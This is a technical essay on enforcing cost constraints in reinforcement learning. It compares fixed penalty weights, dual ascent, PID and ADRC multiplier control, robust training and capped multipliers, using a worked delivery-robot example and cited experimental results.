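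A designer with a simulator could instead sample conditions, estimate the threshold in each and choose a weight above the largest. If the next city comes from the same distribution as 100 sampled ones, the chance that its threshold exceeds all of theirs is at most 1 in 101. That guarantee is useful, but obtaining it would take a lot of computation. Estimating a threshold by relaxing the limit takes about 20 training runs if the designer trains ten agents under each limit. At the 23 core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues needed, 100 cities would take about 46,000 core-hours. The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of city that the simulator never produces.

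The bound from a compliant policy is much easier to compute, since it needs only a ceiling on return and a reliable fallback, but it is also the method most likely to produce a weight far above the threshold.

### The price of a large weight

With a hinge penalty and a perfect optimiser, a large weight has no drawbacks, so the designer could choose 1,000 and ignore the threshold. With a linear penalty, any weight above 4 keeps the courier off shortcut B altogether, so the courier earns 10 euros instead of 12. Hinge penalties have a similar drawback in practice, because the training program has to estimate the average cost from a limited number of runs.

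Suppose the program measures the courier's average time in the zone before each update, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes. If the measured average is above the limit, the penalty pushes the policy towards the safe route with strength κ; otherwise the penalty is zero. The extra income from B pushes the other way with strength 4 in every update. Training settles where the two pushes balance on average, so the penalty must be active in a fraction 4/κ of updates. The table gives the results.

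| Weight κ | Margin κ/κ* | Updates with the penalty active | Average minutes | Average return (euros) | Standard deviation of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 80% | 0.58 | 12.34 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 12.00 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 0.43 | 11.73 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 11.49 | 12 |
| 400 | 100 | 1% | 0.27 | 11.07 | 39.8 |

The weight of 5 is above the threshold, yet the robot exceeds the limit, because the exactness theorem assumes that the program has access to the average cost. A margin of 2 puts the robot on the limit, and larger margins make it more cautious than the operator asked. The loss of income is modest, even at a weight of 400. Noise is a bigger problem, because the standard deviation of the push is √(κ*(κ − κ*)), which is 20 times as large at a weight of 400 as at 5. At 400, most updates push the robot slightly towards B, but about one in a hundred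 pushes it very hard the other way.

Large corrections can destabilise training even without measurement error. If each push changes the average by 0.01 minutes per unit of strength, a robot with a weight of 16 raises its average by 0.04 minutes per update and lowers it by 0.12 after crossing the limit. With a weight of 400, a single correction calls for a drop of 3.96 minutes, so the robot abandons the shortcut and needs about 13 updates to get back to the limit. Smaller steps would shrink the correction but also slow everything else the robot has to learn.

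Smooth penalties have the same difficulty. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, discuss a quadratic penalty for enforcing a chance constraint, which is a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region. They report that a large weight tends to produce rapid oscillations and frequent violations, while a small one leaves serious violations. They compare the penalty to a controller that reacts in proportion to the current error. Such a controller leaves some error if it reacts weakly and overshoots if it reacts strongly.

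In the courier's task, with a quadratic penalty of weight κ and a step size of η, each update multiplies the robot's distance from the resting point by 1 − 2ηκ. The robot overshoots at every update when ηκ exceeds 0.5, and the swings grow when it exceeds 1, so at a step size of 0.01, training is unstable for any weight above 100. A designer who increases the weight tenfold may need to reduce the step size by the same factor.

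Theoretical guarantees also weaken as the weight grows. Belouadah and colleagues bound the number of steps their method needs to come close to a solution, and this bound increases with the maximum they allow for the multiplier. When that maximum is large, the bound includes its seventh power, so doubling the maximum multiplies the bound by up to 128. This is a worst-case bound for a method that adjusts its multiplier, and actual training may slow far less.

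Few measurements show how training deteriorates as a fixed weight grows. The clearest come from single tasks. For example, the circling robot failed at a weight of 5, and training for the therapy chatbots often became unstable above 0.1. If a weight for a whole range of conditions has to be several times the threshold in the training environment, it could easily be large enough to cause such problems.

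### Training one policy for the worst case

Robust constrained reinforcement learning also prepares an agent for a range of conditions, but it does so by choosing one policy for the whole range instead of one weight. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) give an early example in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They choose a set of possible dynamics and look for a policy with the highest worst-case return, subject to a limit on its worst-case cost. A second version uses the worst case only for the cost.

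The researchers first trained an ordinary constrained agent on ten simulated tasks and tested it, without further training, after changing features such as the length of a pole or of a walking robot's thigh. As the changes grew, return fell and the cost rose further above the limit. They then compared ordinary and robust agents on six tasks, with five random seeds each. The robust agents acted only in the normal environment, but the simulator also calculated what each action would have done in three altered versions. The program used the worst of these outcomes to estimate future return and cost. The tests used nine or ten alterations that the agents had not encountered in training.

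The table gives averages over all tasks and test conditions for two underlying algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Excess cost is how far average cost exceeded the limit, or zero for agents that stayed within it. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Training | Return, D4PG | Excess cost, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Excess cost, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
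| Worst-case cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Worst-case return and cost | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Preparing for the worst-case cost reduced the excess by nearly half, while preparing only for the worst-case return hardly changed it. But the robust agents did not reliably comply. The limits were 0.115 in the pole-balancing tasks and 0.1 in the walking tasks, so an average excess of 0.10 is about as large as the limit. In one walking task, though, the robust agents stayed far below the limit, and Mankowitz and colleagues suggest these agents may have been too cautious.

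In that task, the agents trained without robust constraints soon met the limit in the normal environment, and their multipliers fell to zero. The same policies performed poorly on the constraint in the altered environments. A designer who had used the final multiplier as a fixed weight would have set that weight to zero. The robust agents kept a positive multiplier because the program updated it with the worst-case estimate of the constraint cost.

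All these tests used frozen policies, so they measure how well a policy generalises. A robust policy can comply in every condition even if no fixed weight is exact in all of them. Suppose shortcut A takes 2 minutes in one city and 5 in another. A single policy that satisfies the half-minute limit in both cities can use the shortcut on at most 10% of deliveries. It then averages 0.2 minutes in the first city, where a robot trained for that city alone would use the shortcut on 25% of deliveries. Weights just above the two cities' thresholds, 2 and 0.8, would lead to the right policy for each city, but only if the robot retrained there.

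Conversely, a weight can be exact for the robust problem but too small after retraining. Suppose the shortcut takes 2 minutes in both cities, but pays 14 euros in the first and 18 in the second. The worst-case return comes from the first city, so the threshold of the robust problem is 2 and a weight of 3 is exact. The robust policy uses the shortcut on a quarter of deliveries and complies in both cities. The threshold in the second city alone is 4, so if the robot continues training there with the same weight, it learns to take the shortcut every time.

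A city with generous pay allows a high return but makes the threshold harder to meet. An operator who expects further training therefore has to look for the conditions in which breaking the limit increases return the most, and training on the conditions with the lowest return can miss them.

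## Adjusting the weight as conditions change

Instead of choosing one weight for every condition, a designer can let the weight change. Dual ascent, which an operator can run on a copy of the agent to measure the threshold, can also run on the working agent itself. After each period of operation, the program compares the average cost with the limit and sets

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier λ serves as the penalty weight for the next period.

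### What it costs to find the new threshold

Suppose the courier's weight λ is 3 when shortcut B opens, which raises the threshold to 4. The program updates λ once a day with a step size of 0.3, and the robot re-optimises perfectly overnight. Since the robot maximises the Lagrangian, it takes B on every delivery when λ is below 4 and never when λ is above 4.

| Day | λ | Average minutes | Change in λ |
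|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 2 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 2 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 4.35 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 4.20 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 4.05 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 7 | 3.90 | 2 | +0.45 |

From day 3, the pattern repeats every four days. The robot then averages 0.5 minutes and earns 12 euros, the best return within the limit. With a fixed weight of 3, it would have averaged 2 minutes as long as B stayed open.

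The program gets information about B only from the excess. Each day λ increases by η times that day's excess, so the excesses must add up to at least (4 − 3)/0.3 = 3.33 minutes before λ reaches 4. The courier accumulates 4.5 minutes, more than this minimum, because it can correct its behaviour only once a day. In general, the accumulated excess is at least the gap between the new threshold and the old weight, divided by η.

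Dual ascent also lacks the margin that a fixed weight can have. In the training city, it would have held λ near 2. If shortcut A's pay then rose to 15.80 euros, the threshold would be 2.9. A fixed hinge weight of 3 would still enforce the limit, but dual ascent starting from 2 would allow at least 3 minutes of excess before λ reached the threshold.

An operator who expects a change can raise λ in advance. If λ were 8 on the day B opened, the robot would keep to the safe route for 27 days while λ fell towards 4. It would earn 10 euros per delivery during that time instead of 12, so the operator would lose income to get the information but would not incur violations.

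Another option is to keep the hinge penalty and only ever raise its weight. The courier's weight would go from 3 to 4.35 in three days, as before. The robot would then stay at 0.5 minutes every day, because a hinge penalty above the threshold holds it at the limit. However, random errors in the measured cost would also push the weight up a little at a time, and because it never comes down, it would eventually be large enough to make training unstable.

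### Delay, overshoot and oscillation

The overnight optimiser is unrealistic, since most training changes a policy gradually. The robot with a speed limit of 1 shows what happens then. Its loss is ½(z − θ)², where z is its speed and θ the best speed for its work, and its threshold is θ − 1. Suppose training moves z in the direction that lowers the penalised loss, at a rate equal to the slope, while λ grows at α times the excess speed. Combining the two rules gives

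z̈ + ż + α(z − 1) = 0,

where ż is the rate at which the speed changes during training and z̈ is the rate at which ż changes. A mass on a spring with friction obeys the same equation. The step size α acts as the stiffness of the spring, and the friction comes from the curvature of the loss. If α is above 1/4, the speed swings past the limit and back. The swings occur because λ keeps rising until the speed is back at the limit. A straighter trade-off between return and cost provides less friction, and the courier's trade-off is completely straight, so its swings never die out.

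Stooke and colleagues derive the general form of this equation, building on an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988. In the language of control engineering, dual ascent is integral control, because λ is a running sum of past excesses. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_I × running sum of excess + K_P × current excess + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The proportional term, K_P, raises λ as soon as the cost passes the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls. For the speed robot, a proportional term of strength β increases the friction from 1 to 1 + β. The derivative term, K_D, raises λ when the cost is rising, even before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues apply this term only to rises, so that it never slows a fall in cost.

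The table shows what happens if θ jumps from 3 to 5, which raises the threshold from 2 to 4. Total excess is the excess speed added up over time.

| Integral strength α | Proportional strength β | Highest excess speed | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.09 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The proportional term lowers the peak and removes the swings, but it can't bring the total excess below (4 − 2)/α. Once the robot is back at the limit, the current excess is zero, so only the running sum can hold λ at 4. That sum grows only when the robot exceeds the limit. PID control therefore avoids unnecessary violations, but λ can't reach the new threshold without some.

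Increasing the integral strength reduces that minimum, but it can lower returns in larger tasks. Stooke and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. With dual ascent alone, a higher K_I reduced and eventually removed the swings in cost, but returns fell because λ jumped between extremes. Adding proportional control reduced violations over a wide range of K_I while keeping returns high. In one task with a four-legged robot, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

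Stooke and colleagues' argument for a responsive multiplier applies directly to changing conditions. As an agent learns to earn more reward, the upward pressure on its cost can change, so the initial multiplier may not remain suitable. Scaling up the rewards also slows the multiplier's response. When they multiplied the rewards by ten in a simple navigation task, the multiplier, λ, had not reached its full value by the end of training. Their gradient rescaling made the learning curves nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

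### Estimating the disturbance

The settings of a PID controller often need retuning for each task. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this retuning with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). They treat everything that changes the cost, apart from the multiplier λ, as one disturbance, including noise and the effects of the agent's own learning. A small program called an observer estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the update adjusts λ to cancel it. Dual ascent and PID control are special cases of the method.

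The method also replaces the fixed target with a schedule that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. This avoids abrupt corrections by permitting some violations early on. If an operator restarted the schedule when the courier's average jumped to 2 minutes, using a rate of 0.1 per update, it would still permit 1.1 minutes above the limit after ten updates. That rate is one of the values the researchers tested.

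In a task where a simulated racing car has to reach goals among hazards, agents trained with PPO violated the constraint during 81% of training under dual ascent, 72% under PID control and 47% under ADRC. With another algorithm, TD3, the figures were 75%, 73% and 71%. ADRC had the lowest average violation rate in all eight combinations of two tasks and four algorithms, but its rates still ranged from 29% to 71%. These rates cover training, which starts from an untrained policy. In a separate swimming task, policies already trained with PPO violated the constraint 14% of the time under ADRC and 28% under PID control.

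Both this study and the one by Stooke and colleagues tested how well λ responds to changes that come from the agent's own learning. Such changes resemble a gain in capability more than a new shortcut opening up. Neither study changed the environment after the agent had learned to comply.

### Letting a frozen policy read the multiplier

Once an ordinary policy is frozen, changing the penalty weight has no effect on it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* makes the weight, a multiplier λ, an input to the policy. The policy trains on many sampled values of λ, learning to maximise the Lagrangian for each. In use, its parameters stay fixed, but dual ascent keeps updating λ, and the policy's behaviour changes with it.

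The original motive for adjusting λ was to solve problems where no single λ leads to the right behaviour, however long training continues, not to handle distribution shift. The paper's example is an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. The courier has the same difficulty, and gets the right average only by switching between always taking B and never taking it.

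The paper's main theorem shows that the long-run average meets every constraint with probability one. The expected long-run return is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the most the measured quantity can differ from its limit. For the courier, with η = 0.3 and B = 1.5, the shortfall is at most 0.34 euros. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint strictly and that the average over each period is an unbiased estimate of the policy's true average.

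A running multiplier can also correct some failures to generalise. When the growing building site raised the time on shortcut A to 5 minutes, the ordinary frozen courier averaged 1.25 minutes. Suppose the courier had learned to take A when λ is below 2 and the safe route when λ is above 2. One day on A would raise λ by 1.35, and it would take nine days on the safe route to bring λ back below 2. The courier would therefore use A on one day in ten and average 0.5 minutes, without retraining.

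This works because the policy has already learned a safe alternative. The guarantee requires a policy that maximises the Lagrangian under the current conditions, but a frozen policy learned to do so only under the training conditions. If the safe route now crossed a hazard zone for 0.6 minutes, λ would rise without limit and the robot would still exceed 0.5 minutes, even if a new safe street had opened nearby. The guarantee also does not cover the first month, because any finite number of early violations has no effect on a long-run average.

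### A-Lag on unfamiliar tasks

Kwon and colleagues tested a multiplier that changes during use, on tasks the agent had not seen. Their method, A-Lag, starts from a neural network trained to imitate a teacher exploring and then solving many constrained tasks. The network's parameters stay fixed in use, but it can adapt using its record of recent actions, rewards and costs. It also receives how much more cost it may incur in the current episode.

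A-Lag adds an output that predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. The program multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−λĉ) and rescales the results to sum to one. λ starts at zero for each new task. After every episode, the program adds η × (episode cost − budget)/B_max to λ, where B_max is the largest budget in that environment. It then keeps λ between zero and a preset cap. The step size η equals the cap, so an episode that exceeds its budget by half of B_max raises λ by half the cap.

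The five environments were a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles (DarkRoom), two navigation tasks in which the robot could not sense goals or hazards until it reached them (PointGoal and CarGoal), and two running tasks with a hidden speed limit (HalfCheetah and Ant). In the first three, goals and hazards were mostly near the centre during training and near the edge during testing. Tests of the running tasks used speed limits that were not in the training set. Each test lasted 10 to 50 episodes, and the researchers trained three networks per environment with different random seeds.

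They also compared the adaptive multiplier with a fixed one, using the same trained networks. From the fixed values that did not clearly reduce return on training tasks, they chose the one with the lowest violation rate, meaning the share of episodes that exceeded their cost budget. In CarGoal no value met the return condition, so they used the one that came closest. The table gives the fixed result first and the adaptive one second.

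| Environment (fixed λ) | Mean cost | Violation rate | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (0.3) | 3.47, 3.45 | 19.0%, 18.0% | 0.831, 0.832 |
| PointGoal (1) | 10.17, 9.69 | 13.7%, 13.7% | 0.150, 0.164 |
| CarGoal (0.3) | 13.29, 11.80 | 18.7%, 16.4% | 0.484, 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah (0.3) | 3.94, 3.59 | 18.0%, 15.8% | 220.8, 218.5 |
| Ant (10) | 3.49, 4.08 | 17.4%, 18.4% | 274.4, 286.4 |

Mean cost was lower with the adaptive multiplier in four environments and higher in Ant, although the difference in DarkRoom was tiny. It isn't clear whether feedback caused these differences, because the two multipliers also differed in size. On training tasks, the adaptive multiplier peaked well above the fixed value in PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, near it in DarkRoom and below it in Ant. The larger multiplier had the lower cost in each case. Kwon and colleagues point out the difference in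 size and say they did not test a fixed multiplier set to the adaptive one's average.

The Ant result is harder to explain. Mean cost was 3.54 with λ held at zero, and the adaptive multiplier raised it. The violation rate fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the episodes that went over budget exceeded it by more, about 12 on average. A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next action, so it can choose a movement that has a low cost now but leads to speeding later.

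This evidence about penalty weights is indirect, because A-Lag changes the probabilities of actions that a frozen network proposes and never searches for the policy with the highest reward after the penalty. A new high-reward shortcut would matter only if the network happened to use it. The experiment suggests that observed costs can help set a penalty on an unfamiliar task, but it doesn't test whether an adaptive weight can restrain an agent that keeps optimising.

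### When a cap brings the problem back

Designers often cap the multiplier to keep training stable. If the threshold rises above the cap, the adaptive weight becomes a fixed weight that is too small. With a cap of 3.5, the courier's λ would reach 3.5 on the third day after B opened and stay there, and the robot would take B on every delivery from then on. Setting the cap above the bound from a compliant policy (40 for the courier) avoids this as long as the bound holds.

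A-Lag's caps follow a different rule. Kwon and colleagues tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks and set the cap at the largest value up to which return stayed above 75% of its level without a penalty. The caps were 1 for DarkRoom, 10 for CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 for PointGoal and Ant. This rule limits how much return the agent may lose on the training tasks, but meeting the constraint on an unfamiliar task may require a larger loss. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at 25–46% of the cap, which leaves some room, though λ may still have reached the cap on individual tasks.

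A cap on λ can also give an operator a warning that a fixed weight does not. If λ stays at its cap while the cost remains above the limit, either the cap is too low or no available policy meets the limit, and the operator needs to intervene in both cases.

In the augmented Lagrangian method, the designer can cap one part of the penalty and leave the other uncapped. Zhang and colleagues, whose network estimates a separate multiplier λ for each state, use this method to stabilize training. For a violation F, the penalty is λF + ½ρF², where ρ is the penalty factor. After each round, λ increases by ρF. When violations remain too large, the program also multiplies ρ by a constant, up to a cap, but the update rule sets no upper limit on λ.

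For the speed robot, capping ρ only slows the correction. When θ jumps from 3 to 5, λ has to rise from 2 to 4. If ρ is capped at 1 and the robot optimises fully in each round, its excess speed starts at 1 and halves every round. With a cap of 3, the excess starts at 0.5 and shrinks by a factor of four every round. But if the designer also capped λ at 3, the robot with ρ = 1 would permanently exceed the limit by 0.5.

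Zhang and colleagues justify capping ρ by saying that a finite value above some threshold makes the augmented objective exact. This is true only when λ is already correct. At ρ = 3 and λ = 2, for example, the robot still exceeds the limit by 0.5. Their convergence proof also assumes diminishing returns, with a concave return and a convex cost. Without that assumption, a cap on ρ can cause a lasting failure.

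A small example from *Position* is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. Even with the correct λ, the augmented objective has a minimum there only if ρ exceeds (1 − ε²)^(−3/2), which is about 1.5 when ε is 0.5 and about 12 when ε is 0.9. With ρ capped at 10, the method could therefore settle on the solution when ε is 0.5 but not when ε is 0.9.

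### The case for constraints over fixed penalties

*Position* uses the same problem to argue against fixed linear penalties in deep learning. If the weight on sin x is below 1, the best choice is π/2, which ignores the constraint. If it is above 1, the best choice is 0, which satisfies the constraint by far more than necessary. No weight gives the right answer, but dual ascent with a strong enough proportional term found it at every limit the researchers tried.

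The paper's criticism does not apply to hinge penalties, because it explicitly exempts methods that penalize only violations. When ε is 0.5, a hinge penalty is exact if its weight is above 1.73. But this threshold also changes with the limit, and is about 4.36 when ε is 0.9. A hinge weight fixed at 3 would therefore enforce the limit when ε is 0.5 but not when ε is 0.9.

The paper's second argument is that weights are hard to choose. In one experiment, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. None of the fixed weights the researchers tried produced an average of 70%, but dual ascent did over a wide range of step sizes. A poor penalty weight changes the problem the program solves, rather than just making it solve the right problem badly, as a poor step size does.

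The third argument concerns accountability. Relaxing a limit from 0.5 minutes to 1 visibly changes the requirement, but lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 1.9 can pass for routine tuning even though it may remove the requirement altogether. This argument is even stronger when conditions change, because the requirement can then disappear without anyone editing the weight. A fine of 3 euros a minute may be strict in one city and ineffective in another, while a limit of half a minute means the same in every city.

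However, stating the limit does not enforce it after training. *Position* acknowledges that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data. If dual ascent stops when training ends, the designer has either a frozen policy, which may not generalise, or a final multiplier with almost no margin. Dual ascent's advantage under changing conditions comes from continuing to measure the cost and adjust the weight.

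### Faulty signals and irreversible harm

An adaptive weight depends on accurate measurements of the constrained quantity, and if they become unreliable, continued adjustment can remove a safeguard that a large fixed penalty would have preserved. Suppose the courier's detector starts to miss 80% of the time spent in hazard zones. Even if the robot takes B on every delivery, the detector registers an average of 0.4 minutes, which is below the limit, so dual ascent lowers λ to zero. A fixed linear fine of 25 euros a minute would still charge 10 euros for each trip on B, more than the 8 euros the robot gains, and would keep it on the safe route.

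The violations needed to find a new threshold may also be unacceptable. If the courier makes 40 deliveries a day, it takes B 120 times in the three days before λ first passes 4. An operator might accept this if each trip only wore down the robot's tyres. But if each trip had a one in a thousand chance of seriously injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury would be about 11%. Measuring injuries instead of minutes would be worse, because most days would have no injuries and the weight would keep falling until someone was hurt.

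Hard limits on actions suit irreversible harm better. If a zone is closed to the route planner, the planner stays out however much pay rises, so the operator doesn't need to know the threshold. The operator could close the most dangerous zones completely and use an adaptive weight to control average time in the others, much as the control engineers reserve hard constraints for safety.

But a hard limit has to cover the right actions, and changing conditions make that difficult too. Closing every zone on last year's map would not keep the courier out of a building site that opened this morning. A shield that forecasts danger could cover new sites, but only if its model recognises them. The penalties that some shields apply are also finite. Strict limits can also leave the courier with no permitted route, so the operator has to provide a safe fallback, such as stopping and refusing the delivery.
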